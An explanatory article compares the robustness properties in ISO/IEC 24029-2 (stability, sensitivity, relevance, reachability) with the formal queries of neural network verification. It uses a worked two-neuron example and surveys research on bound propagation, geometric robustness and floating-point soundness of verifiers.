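# How the robustness properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2 correspond to the properties studied in neural network verification

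## The standard, and what a verification tool can be asked

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training. Standards committees call it robust if it maintains its level of performance when circumstances change. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving statements about a system, for instance that it behaves correctly on every input in some set, whereas testing tries only a sample. Engineers have long used these methods on conventional software. Neural network verification is the newer research field that develops their use on neural networks.

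The standard and the research field share most of their concerns, but the standard defines its four robustness properties (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) in ordinary sentences, while researchers use formulas. Verification tools accept properties only as formulas. To support a claim about one of the four properties with a tool's result, someone therefore has to translate the standard's definition into a formula, and an English sentence can often be translated in more than one way.

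### Part 2 and the rest of the series

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published the 23-page ISO/IEC 24029-2 in August 2023. It is Part 2 of a series on assessing how robust neural networks are, and its subtitle is *Methodology for the use of formal methods*. Their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, prepared it in collaboration with CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the European standards organisations' committee on artificial intelligence. The standard covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties, and is intended for developers who have to assess networks they use.

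Part 1 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (March 2021), is a technical report, so it gives background and sets no requirements. It sorts assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. It lists only two goals for formal methods, "interpolation stability" and "maximum stable space" for resistance to perturbation. Sensitivity, relevance and reachability are not among these goals.

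The 2021 report also notes that a robust system can be unstable and a stable system can fail to be robust. For example, a network that forecasts a rapidly changing quantity may need outputs that change sharply with every change of input, and it can stay accurate throughout. A classifier that outputs "car" for every image is perfectly stable, but it misclassifies every image of an aircraft. The report still treats stability as a strong indicator of robustness because it makes outcomes more predictable. That is reasonable, but a tool that proves a network's outputs are stable has not proved that they remain correct.

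National standards bodies voted on the enquiry draft of Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2022) between 12 July and 4 October 2022. The draft has the same main title as the published standard but differs from it in several definitions. ISO/IEC registered a final draft for approval in January 2023 and published the standard that summer. The European standards bodies adopted Part 1, a technical report, under its original title that December (CEN-CENELEC, 2023).

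Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in the latest available record, ISO's June 2026 list of SC 42's work. The list puts it at stage 40.60 (close of voting), though it may have advanced since. Work on Part 3 began on 22 August 2023, three weeks after Part 2 was published, according to the project entry at DIN, the German standards institute. The British standards body released the draft for comment on 2 February 2026 (BSI, 2026), and voting closed on 28 April, according to ISO/IEC's project record as reproduced by the Serbian standards institute. The June list shows Part 2 as published, with no amendment, corrigendum or revision, so the 2023 text is the one to use.

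ISO/IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods*, restates the four properties and cites Part 2 as a normative reference. However, a note in the draft describes its concepts as only "partly aligned" with Clause 5 of Part 2, which contains the four properties, because statistical assessment uses the concepts differently. The draft is useful evidence of how the same subcommittee understands its own terms, but it cannot settle what Part 2 means.

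### Requirements, properties and criteria

Standards use a few verbs in fixed senses. The ISO/IEC Directives (2021), the drafting rules for all ISO and IEC committees, reserve "shall" for requirements, which a user must satisfy to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility or capability.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets requirements ("shall") for stability and sensitivity criteria, but recommendations ("should") for relevance and reachability criteria. A stability criterion shall define at least the input domain, the output values and the expected property, and a sensitivity criterion shall define at least the domain and the thresholds. A relevance criterion should present its domain and the expected results or, if those results can't be defined in advance, at least the method for evaluating them. A reachability criterion should hold for a given set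 of initial states. An assessor who reports a stability result without its domain therefore breaks a requirement, whereas omitting the domain from a relevance result only departs from a recommendation.

Part 2 uses "may" to permit assessors to compare networks by a stability, sensitivity or relevance criterion. It uses "shall" for the conditions on all three. The networks have to perform the same task on the same domain, and the criterion has to prove the same objective.

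Part 2 distinguishes a property from a criterion. A property expresses what somebody expects of the network, for example that small errors in a sensor reading don't change its decision. A criterion states that expectation over a named domain, the set of inputs to which the claim applies, so that it is possible to determine whether the claim holds. ISO/IEC takes its general definition of a criterion, a rule on which someone can base a judgment, from an older standard. It adds that a stability criterion applies to the domain itself, not to a set of examples from it or to the training or validation data. This addition makes formal methods necessary, because a high score on a validation set, however large, does not establish that a stability criterion is met.

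The distinction between a property and a criterion is not perfectly sharp. The subclause on the stability property mentions "a specific domain" and allows a property to be phrased as a question about a threshold, which is most of what a criterion needs. In practice, a criterion is more completely specified. "The output should not change much" is a property, but a tool cannot check it until someone specifies the set of inputs and defines "much".

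ISO/IEC says that the set of robustness properties in Clause 5 is not exhaustive and that new ones may emerge. An assessor can therefore legitimately verify a property that Clause 5 omits, but has to take the definition from somewhere else and defend it.

### From a network to a query

Verification starts by treating the network as a mathematical function. ISO/IEC introduces the idea with an image classifier, which takes pixel intensities as input, computes a probability for each class, and outputs the label with the highest probability. N(x) denotes the output on input x. Once the weights stop changing after training, N is a fixed function, and statements about it are true or false.

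Inside N, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A network whose activation functions are all of this kind is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions with straight edges, and inside each region the network is a linear function plus a constant. ISO/IEC wrote in 2023 that most current networks are of this type. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, are harder to verify, and Part 2 identifies their self-attention layers as the most challenging part.

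A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how all this works:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Its decision is "yes" when f is above 1 and "no" otherwise. At the input (2, 1), the first neuron receives 2 + 1 = 3 and the second receives 2 − 1 = 1. Both sums are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Then f(2, 1) = 3 − 1 = 2, so the decision is "yes".

Each neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative. Two neurons have four combinations of these states, so there are four regions. The gradient in the table shows how fast f rises per unit of x1 and per unit of x2.

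| Region | Active neurons | f(x1, x2) | Gradient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | both | 2·x2 | (0, 2) | f(2, 1) = 2 |
| x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 < 0 | first | x1 + x2 | (1, 1) | f(0, 2) = 2 |
| x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | second | −x1 + x2 | (−1, 1) | f(0, −2) = −2 |
| x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 − x2 < 0 | neither | 0 | (0, 0) | f(−2, 0) = 0 |

Around (2, 1) the first input has no influence and the second counts double. In the bottom region neither input matters. Along the two lines where regions meet, f is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly, so the gradient has no single value. The table also shows why verification can require so much computation. A network with n such neurons can have up to 2^n combinations, so checking every region soon becomes impossible as n grows. ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to scale.

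A verification query is a statement of the form "for every x in D, N(x) lies in Y", where D is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The tool returns one of three results. "Proved" means the statement holds for all of D. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, an input in D whose output falls outside Y. "Unknown" means the tool could not establish either result. Part 2 has the same scheme, in which one defines the system in a model, defines the requirement mathematically, and then applies a formal method that yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

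Let D be the square of inputs whose coordinates are each within 0.2 of those of (2, 1). The question is whether f is above 1 everywhere in D. Interval arithmetic is a simple way to answer it, carrying a lower and an upper bound through the network instead of a single number. In D, x1 runs from 1.8 to 2.2 and x2 from 0.8 to 1.2. The first neuron's sum is then between 2.6 and 3.4 and the second's is between 0.6 and 1.4, so their difference is at least 2.6 − 1.4 = 1.2. Since this is above 1, the result is "proved".

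The same method fails if the square extends 0.4 in each direction from its center. The sums now range from 2.2 to 3.8 and from 0.2 to 1.8, so the lower bound on f drops to 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4. That is below 1, so interval arithmetic returns "unknown". Yet the statement is true, because f equals 2·x2 throughout the square and x2 is at least 0.6 there, so f never goes below 1.2. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest first sum, which needs x1 = 1.6, with the largest second sum, which needs x1 = 2.4, and no single input has both. Cutting the square into five vertical strips of width 0.16 raises the lower bound to 1.04 in each strip, which proves the statement for the whole square.

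At 0.6 on each side the statement is false, because the square now contains the input (2, 0.4), where f = 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8 and the decision is "no". Running the network once on that input refutes the statement. Testing can find such inputs, but no finite number of test runs could have proved the statement for the square at 0.4 on each side, which contains infinitely many inputs.

A verification tool is sound if everything it reports as proved is true and every counterexample it returns is genuine. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts instead of returning "unknown". Interval arithmetic is sound, because its bounds never exclude a value that the network can produce, but the square at 0.4 shows that it is incomplete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Unsoundness is still the more serious fault for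 an assessor, because it can put a false claim into a safety file, whereas incompleteness wastes effort.

ISO/IEC draws a similar contrast in the Part 3 draft, which says that formal methods can be sound but may be incomplete, while statistical methods are not sound but can find counterexamples. The draft explains incompleteness as being "unable to check all properties", which is slightly inaccurate, because interval arithmetic proved the claim about f on the smaller square but failed to prove the same property on the larger one.

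Even a sound tool proves properties only of a model of the network, normally a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds. On an input where f is exactly 1, the decision is "no", but any upward rounding error changes it to "yes". The Part 3 draft therefore calls for assessors to re-examine a network when deployment changes its arithmetic or the order of its operations, and refers to subclause 7.4 of Part 2 for details of those transformations.

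### When a sentence and a formula correspond

We can compare a sentence from the standard with a formula from research by applying both to the same network, domain and threshold and looking at the verdicts. The possible outcomes fall into four grades.

- Exact: sentence and formula give the same verdict for every network, domain and threshold.
- Exact once fixed: the verdicts agree, but only after someone has made a choice that the standard leaves open, such as how to measure distance between inputs, which threshold to apply, which method of scoring inputs to use, or how to model the environment.
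- Looser: the sentence and the formula address the same concern, but some network still receives different verdicts after every open choice has been made. Often one of the two implies the other and not the reverse.
- Absent: Clause 5 contains no sentence to which the formula could correspond.

Two properties don't match exactly if even one network satisfies one but not the other, and we can often find such a network by hand using the two-neuron example. Proving that they match requires an argument that covers all networks, because examples alone can't establish it.

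In the introduction to Part 2, ISO/IEC presents an image classifier and asks whether the network outputs a different label if someone modifies the value of an arbitrary pixel. It describes this as a statement that is either true or false for a given network and image. But "arbitrary" is ambiguous, so the question could be whether at least one change to one pixel alters the label or whether every such change does.

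The two readings give different answers on the example network. If x1 and x2 are pixels with values from 0 to 3 and the input is (2, 1), moving x2 to 0.4 changes the decision to "no", while moving it to 1.2 gives f = 2.4 and leaves the decision at "yes". So at least one change alters the decision, but not every change does. The first reading is surely the intended one, and the 2022 draft expressed it more clearly, as whether the network *can* output a different label. Even under that reading, the result depends on the permitted values. If each pixel may move by no more than 0.4, no single change alters the decision, as the proof for the larger square implies. The correspondence is exact once the reading and the range of values are fixed, and for 8-bit images the format fixes the range.

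Other passages in the series need similar care, and one contains a mistake. Model checking is a technique in which an algorithm works through the possible states of a model and determines whether a specification holds in them, but definition 3.16 in the published Part 2 describes it as a "formal expression of a theory". The 2022 draft defined the term "model" there, followed by "model checking" in angle brackets to label the subject field in which the definition applied. In the published text, the label has replaced the term, almost certainly through an editing accident. The rest of the document uses "model checking" in its normal sense, in the introduction as one formal method beside solvers and abstract interpretation, and later as a way to check a simplified substitute for a recurrent network. The mistake matters little here because none of the four properties depends on definition 3.16.

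The terminology also has smaller inconsistencies. A note in Part 2 gives ReLU as an example of a "linear" activation function, although it is only piecewise linear, and the bend at zero is why verification is difficult. The definition of a binarized neural network refers to binary parameters, but the subclause on such networks refers to binary activations. Two key words also change meaning between Part 1 and Part 2. Part 1, the 2021 report, uses "sensitivity" for the true positive rate of a classifier and "relevance" as another name for precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Part 2 uses the same words for properties that have little to do with these measures.

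The definitions of the four properties also received different amounts of scrutiny. The draft put to the enquiry vote in 2022 defined ten terms, including stability and sensitivity, while the published standard defines eighteen. Relevance and reachability already had subclauses in Clause 5 of the draft, but their definitions were added to Clause 3 only after the vote had closed. Where a one-line definition in Clause 3 differs from the fuller text in Clause 5, Clause 5 is usually the better guide to what the committee meant.

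## The standard's "domain" and the input set of a query

ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines the domain, the input set D of a query, as the set of possible inputs "characterized by attributes of the environment". An attribute is a property that a person or a machine can distinguish quantitatively or qualitatively, such as the maximum length of a sentence or the size of a face in a picture. A verification tool instead needs constraints on the numbers that enter the network, and the way somebody derives these constraints from the attributes can change the verdict.

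### Finite sets and boxes of real numbers

Part 2 defines a bounded object as one represented by a finite number of attributes, and a bounded domain as a set containing a finite number of objects. In mathematics, a set of points is bounded if it fits inside some box, even if it has infinitely many points. A finite set of points is therefore bounded in both senses. A box of real numbers, such as the interval from 0 to 1, is bounded only in the mathematical sense because it contains infinitely many points.

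ISO/IEC illustrates its definition with 8-bit colour images of n pixels, of which there are at most 256^(3n). Even for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, there are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possibilities. If each pixel may move only one brightness level up or down from a given image, there are still up to about 10^374 variants. Nobody can run a network on all of them, so most tools replace the finite set with a box of real numbers that encloses it.

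To see the effect of this replacement in the example network, let x1 lie between 1.7 and 2.3 and x2 between 0.45 and 1.3, and suppose sensors record both in multiples of 0.2. The domain then has twelve members, which combine three values of x1 with four of x2. Both neurons are active everywhere in the box, so f = 2·x2, and the minimum of f depends only on the smallest value of x2.

| Values x2 can take | Smallest x2 | f there | Is the answer always "yes"? |
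|---|---|---|---|
| multiples of 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | yes |
| multiples of 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | no, because f is not above 1 |
| all real numbers | 0.45 | 0.9 | no |

If the claim held on the real box, it would also hold for every recorded input, since they all lie in the box. But a proof for the twelve recorded inputs does not establish the claim for the rest of the box, so it would not cover the additional inputs that a finer sensor could record.

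An assessor must also check that a tool's counterexamples lie in the domain. On the real box, a tool could return (2, 0.45), which the coarse sensor cannot record. An assessor who accepted this as a refutation would reject a network that is correct on its whole domain. Shrinking the box to the outermost recorded values, x1 from 1.8 to 2.2 and x2 from 0.6 to 1.2, solves the problem here because f is then at least 1.2. This won't always work, since another network's output could dip between two recorded values.

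Part 2 does not rule out domains that are boxes of real-valued inputs. It requires clearly defined attributes, so that the domain contains bounded objects, and recommends bounding the attributes in the robustness specification. A point with two real coordinates is a bounded object, and a note to the definition of "domain" allows the domain itself to be unbounded. In a report of results, "verified on a bounded domain" could refer to a finite list or to a continuous region, so the report should state which values each input can take.

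### The type of number in a query

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares tools on networks stored in ONNX, a common file format, with specifications written in a query language called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 of that language cannot specify what kind of number an input is. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds a type to every input and output. One type is float32, the 32-bit format in which most networks run. It has at most 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, so a domain of float32 inputs is bounded in Part 2's sense. The type "real" makes the domain continuous, and a user who chooses it accepts that the result may not hold for the program that runs.

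A VNN-LIB query asks whether any input satisfies a list of conditions, so the assessor writes the negation of the claim. For the example network, the conditions are the four limits on x1 and x2 together with f ≤ 1. An input that satisfies them all is a counterexample, and if there is none, the claim holds. Neither "float32" nor "real" restricts an input to a sensor's steps of 0.2. The assessor can add that restriction by listing the allowed values as alternatives (x2 = 0.6 or x2 = 0.8, and so on), but an 8-bit image needs up to 256 alternatives for every pixel.

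### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

Float32 restricts the calculation as well as the inputs. The format keeps 24 significant binary digits, and the program rounds any result that needs more. At the input (16,777,216, 1), the example network's two sums are 16,777,217 and 16,777,215, so f is 2 and the decision is "yes". But 16,777,217 needs 25 binary digits, so a float32 program rounds it to 16,777,216, computes f = 1 and outputs "no". A tool that uses exact real arithmetic could correctly prove "yes" for a small box around this input, and the deployed program would still output "no" at the box's centre. Near (2, 1), rounding changes f by less than a millionth.

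Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can be exploited systematically. They trained one classifier on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and chose 32 images from each for which the verifier MIPVerify had proved that no small change alters the decision. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, used the verifier to compute the permitted variant closest to a changed decision, and altered that variant's pixels by tiny random amounts. They repeated the search for five PyTorch implementations of the same layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a permitted variant that changed the decision, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The success rate ranged from 1 in 32 to 25 in 32 and was highest for a fast algorithm with large rounding errors.

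The images were dimmed to put them at the limit of what the verifier could prove, so this experiment alone doesn't show that ordinary inputs are at risk. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations for unaltered test images, inside their certified radius.

An incomplete verifier has some protection because its overestimates leave a margin. The incomplete verifier CROWN proved robustness for 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones, so it made no false claim on those. When Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights themselves, they defeated CROWN too, by exploiting the way verifiers merge neurons that are always active with the next layer. In the example network, merging gives 2·x2, which is exactly 2 at the large input above, whereas the program that computes both sums separately gets 1. Jia and Rinard also reject the remedy of verifying a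 slightly larger distance than one claims, because without a bound on the rounding error, nobody knows how much larger it has to be.

Many newer tools account for rounding in their own calculations, but they do so to bound the exact real-number output, which the deployed program doesn't compute. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks to expose the difference. They gave an MNIST classifier a hidden neuron that computes a sum such as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. Evaluated from left to right, this sum is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. In other versions, the neuron's result depends on the order of the additions. The network's accuracy is either a normal 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on the neuron's result. One order-sensitive network switched between the two on the same graphics processor and library when the batch size changed from ten images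 to one.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the sabotage in the precision-sensitive network and in the hardest of three order-sensitive networks, but caught it in the easiest. The hardest network never malfunctioned in any environment they tried, so in that case the tools could not rule out a failure that nobody observed.

Rounding in the calculation can produce false certificates even when the input domain is finite. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) attacked a certifier that had been formally proved correct, but only for real arithmetic. At the usual distances, a search over 8-bit images found no false certificates for three normally trained classifiers. Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and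 cancelled its effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an 8-bit image within the certified distance that the network classified differently when run. The same change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

Murray's certifier adds a bound on the rounding error to the margin it requires. The effect depends on the number format. In 64-bit arithmetic, it certifies as many images as it does without the bound. In 32-bit arithmetic, the certified share falls from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a 64-bit run raises the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. In 16-bit arithmetic, no images are certified. An assessor who moves a verified network to a chip with lower-precision arithmetic could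 therefore lose the whole guarantee.

Verifying the program code directly would avoid the mismatch, since software verifiers model the machine's finite-precision arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such verifiers on 912 small C programs containing neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so this approach is not yet practical. The benchmark also shows that textbook properties can easily fail in code. The activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases over the real numbers, but in float32 its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Jia and Rinard instead suggest building the network on coarse fixed steps, so that the program and verifier round identically.

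The introduction to Part 2 describes a model that "precisely captures all possible behaviours of the system". A real-number model of a float32 program does not meet that description, however good the tool. The statistical tests that the Part 3 draft recommends after a change of arithmetic would expose the Szász networks immediately if assessors ran the tests in an environment that triggers the sabotage. But random sampling would probably miss Murray's 24 images, which took a targeted search to find. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation, a common technique, becomes sound for the deployed program if it follows that program's fixed order of operations, precision and rounding. To apply it this way, an assessor needs a record of the hardware, the library and the batch size as well as the network file.

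### From an attribute to an input set

Most of the literature defines the input set as a distance ball, which contains all inputs within ε of a reference input. The most common distance measure is the largest change in any one coordinate, which makes the ball a box where each pixel can change independently by up to ε. Part 2's example of a local robustness property uses an attribute instead. If the network correctly classifies an image as a car, the property requires the same answer for every rotation of that image within 5 degrees.

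A result for a ball can't substitute for this claim. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a rotation of 5 degrees shifts the content near the corners by about 14 pixels, so a black pixel can turn white. A ball large enough to include that change would let every other pixel change as much, so it would contain pictures of nearly anything. Even a small ball contains speckled versions of the car that no rotation produces.

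According to ISO/IEC 24029-2, attributes allow a developer to generate another instance in the domain from an existing one. When the attribute is a rotation angle θ, this is a function g that takes θ and returns an input, and D is the set of all g(θ) for θ between −5 and 5 degrees. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) defines g for images. To find the value of a pixel in the rotated image, one rotates its position back by θ to get the corresponding point in the original. That point usually lies between four pixels, so one averages their brightness, giving nearer pixels more weight.

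The resulting query's only unknown is the angle, but every pixel depends on the angle's sine and cosine, and computing the exact set of rotated images is intractable. Tools therefore use a simpler set that contains all the rotated images. A proof for this larger set covers every rotation, but a failed proof may be due to an image that is not a rotation of the original.

The smallest box around an input set can contain inputs that change the decision. Suppose the example network's inputs are the two components of a velocity, measured as (0.6, 0.8), and the true direction may be up to 30 degrees further anticlockwise. The possible inputs then form an arc from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.12, 0.99). On this arc f equals x1 + x2 and falls from 1.4 to 1.11, so the decision is always "yes". But the smallest box around the arc also contains (0.12, 0.8), where f is 0.92 and the decision is "no".

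Splitting the range at 15 degrees solves this, because f is at least 1.17 on the box around the first half of the arc and at least 1.04 on the box around the second. It also helps to bound each input as a function of the angle. With θ in degrees, x1 is at least 0.6 − 0.0161·θ and x2 is at least 0.8 + 0.0064·θ. Their sum is therefore at least 1.4 − 0.0097·θ, which stays above 1.1 over the whole range without splitting it.

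Cohen and colleagues do both for images. For each pixel, they compute the value at a few sample angles and fit one straight line below these values and one above. They then move the lines outwards far enough to cover any value the pixel could take between samples. On 100 MNIST images with rotations of up to ±30 degrees, they certified 86 when they cut the range into pieces of 6 degrees and 98 with pieces of 1 degree. The network classifies 98 of the images correctly without any rotation. It was the same network both times, so the 12 missing proofs were due to the larger pieces and not the network.

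Plain boxes do much worse than straight lines. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, an older tool that uses boxes certified no more than 23% of images however finely it divided the range, and at the finest setting it needed 443 seconds per image. The straight lines certified 65% in 1.9 seconds. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) gets tighter shapes by replacing each line with several connected segments. In Cohen and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, this certified 91 images instead of 86 with the same 6-degree pieces, but took 28.3 seconds per image instead of 1.14.

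The closest published case to the 5 degrees in Part 2's example is a network for TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 18 of 100 images. The other 82 can include images that the network misclassifies without any rotation, images whose classification changes under rotation, and images that the method could not decide. Many researchers have accepted weaker guarantees to avoid this limitation. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) reports that most work of that period turned to random sampling, which gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a proof. That guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the network, which may need 10,000 runs per image.

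Even for rotation, the standard's domain corresponds exactly to a query's input set only once the averaging rule, the centre of rotation and the fill for the empty corners are fixed, and Part 2 does not specify them. Averaging also produces pixel values that are not whole brightness levels. If the system stores the rotated picture in 8 bits, each pixel can differ from the value in the proof by up to half a level, and the bounds must allow for this. ISO/IEC's medical example, in which a patient's orientation changes slightly between scans, is harder still because turning a body in three dimensions is not equivalent to rotating a two-dimensional picture.

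Translation is easiest when the attributes are the network's inputs, as with the distances and speeds in an aircraft collision avoidance system, because their permitted ranges form a box. Text is harder to translate. If each of ten words in a sentence has four permitted synonyms, the domain is a finite set of 5^10, or about 9.8 million, sentences, but a box around the words' numerical codes would also contain points that correspond to no word. If the domain allows sentences up to a maximum length, the assessor needs one query for each length or has to pad shorter sentences with blanks, because a VNN-LIB query fixes the size of the input.

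Some attributes in Part 2 have no obvious translation into a query's input set. Its face-capture example includes half-profile views in which "most of the facial features are still visible". Assessors can collect such pictures and test the network on them, but they cannot pose a query until somebody writes a function that generates every picture the phrase is meant to cover.

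## Stability and local robustness

Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines stability as the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed". Clause 5 adds that the inputs vary over a specific domain, and it allows a stability property to be expressed in closed or open form. The closed form is a yes-or-no question ("is the variation under this threshold?"), while the open form is answered with a set or a size ("what is the largest stable domain?"). A stability criterion has to state the output value space, which for a classifier is its set of possible labels.

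According to a note to the definition, a more stable network is "less likely" to change its output when the input changes are noise. This compares probabilities, whereas a criterion must hold for every input in the domain, so a network can fail a criterion even if noise rarely changes its output. The example network's decision is "yes" at (2, 1). If each coordinate may move by up to 0.51, the decision changes to "no" where x2 is at or below 0.5. These inputs make up only about 1% of the square, so random noise would rarely produce one. Formal methods can determine whether the criterion holds, but statistical methods are needed to estimate how often the decision changes.

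According to ISO/IEC, a stability property suits domains where the expected behaviour has some regularity. For chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences lead to very different outcomes, assessors should use it only to compare networks.

### One decision for the whole domain

For a classifier, ISO/IEC makes the claim concrete: the criterion assesses whether a particular decision holds for every input in the domain. If class(x) is the label that the network gives to x, the translation is

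for every x in D, class(x) = c.

Local robustness, the property that most verification research considers according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), starts from a reference input x0 and a distance ε:

for every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x0).

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring distance. If D is the ball of radius ε around x0 and c is class(x0), the two formulas are equivalent for every network and every ε. This remains true if c is not specified in advance and the claim is only that all inputs in D share one decision, because x0 lies in D and so that decision must be class(x0).

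The correspondence also holds when D is not a ball. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) defines local robustness for any neighbourhood that contains x0, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines it for any input region, without a reference input. For classification, the correspondence is therefore exact when both definitions use the same D and c.

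*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) notes that ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on machine learning then in preparation, also uses "stability" for local robustness.

### The predicted class or the correct class

Papers differ on how to define c. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* uses the class that the network predicts at x0, whereas *When to Trust AI* (2023) uses the ground-truth label of x0. The choice matters only if the network misclassifies x0. Suppose the correct class at (2, 1) is "no", but the example network outputs "yes" there and at every input within 0.3 of it in each coordinate. The claim is then true if c is the predicted class but false if c is the correct class, because (2, 1) itself is a counterexample.

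The wording of Part 2 supports both readings. We can check whether an output "remains the same", as in the definition, without knowing the right answer. But ISO/IEC says that a stability criterion relies on existing information about the expected output, which the developer may already have or may obtain by simulation. The standard's example of a local property also starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. The correct class is therefore the better reading for a criterion.

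In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) prefer to define robustness by the predicted class rather than the correct class when robustness is a training goal. A penalty based on the correct class also applies to a network that is robust around an image but misclassifies it, so it mixes accuracy with robustness. That is a good reason to use the predicted class in training, but an assessor who does the same could certify a stable misclassification, which would not be useful.

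An assessor can avoid the problem by using only reference inputs that the network classifies correctly, since both readings then agree. Longuet and colleagues do this and report the share of these inputs around which the network's decision stays the same. A report of this share should also give the network's accuracy, because a network that classified only 10 of 100 images correctly but was robust around all 10 would score 100%.

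Longuet and colleagues also show why a criterion has to specify its output values. They verified two small networks that detect faults in reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. Each network reports either no fault or a fault at one of three levels of urgency. When the researchers scaled the sensor signal by more than 2%, the reported class often changed. They then changed only the output value space, merging the three levels into a single answer, "fault". The networks were quite robust to the same scaling under this definition, because many of the earlier changes had only been from one level to another.

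Their result also does not guarantee robustness to all sensor noise. They could not compute every input that the noise might produce after preprocessing, so they applied the noise ten times and drew a box around the results. A proof on this box covers only the inputs inside it, and the box can omit some possible inputs and include some impossible ones.

### How a tool settles the claim around (2, 1)

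The claim to verify is that the decision at (2, 1) holds for every input within 0.3 of that point in each coordinate. The first neuron's sum lies between 2.4 and 3.6, and the second's between 0.4 and 1.6. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds f between 0.8 and 3.2 and returns "unknown", as it did for the square at 0.4. But the claim is true, because f actually ranges from 1.4 to 2.6.

The intervals show that both sums are positive throughout the square, so both neurons are always active and f = 2·x2, which is at least 2·0.7 = 1.4. A tool can derive this bound only if it keeps the sums as expressions in x1 and x2, so that x1 cancels.

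Bound propagation carries bounds through a network layer by layer, and interval arithmetic is its simplest form. Linear bound propagation gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the network's inputs, and substitutes numbers only at the end. CROWN, one of the verifiers in Jia and Rinard's experiments, works this way.

These expressions are exact as long as every neuron is either always active or always inactive on the domain. Otherwise the tool has to enclose the bend of ReLU between straight lines, which costs precision. Take the square around (1, 1) with 0.4 in each direction, where f(1, 1) = 2. The second sum, x1 − x2, now runs from −0.8 to 0.8. On that range, ReLU(z) never exceeds 0.5·z + 0.4, the line that joins its two end points. Putting this line in place of the second ReLU gives

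f ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.4 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.4.

The right-hand side is 0.8 at the worst corner, (0.6, 0.6), so the tool returns "unknown", even though f is never below 1.2 on this square.

Branch-and-bound can complete the proof. The tool splits the problem at the undecided neuron and computes bounds for each branch. If the second neuron is active, f = 2·x2, which is at least 1.2. If it is inactive, f = x1 + x2, which is also at least 1.2. The claim holds in both branches, so it holds for the whole square. If the bounds had been too loose to prove the claim in one branch, the tool would have split that branch again, either at another neuron or by dividing the input domain, as with the five strips in the first calculation. Tight bounds settle branches early, before there are too many to check.

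A solver searches for a counterexample, using a list of constraints that describes the network and includes two cases for each ReLU, active and inactive. On the square of 0.3 around (2, 1), the input ranges rule out every combination except both ReLUs being active. A counterexample would then need f ≤ 1, which requires x2 ≤ 0.5, but x2 is at least 0.7. No counterexample exists, so the claim is true. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), such as Marabou, treat the cases as logical alternatives. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) represents each choice by a variable that is 0 or 1.

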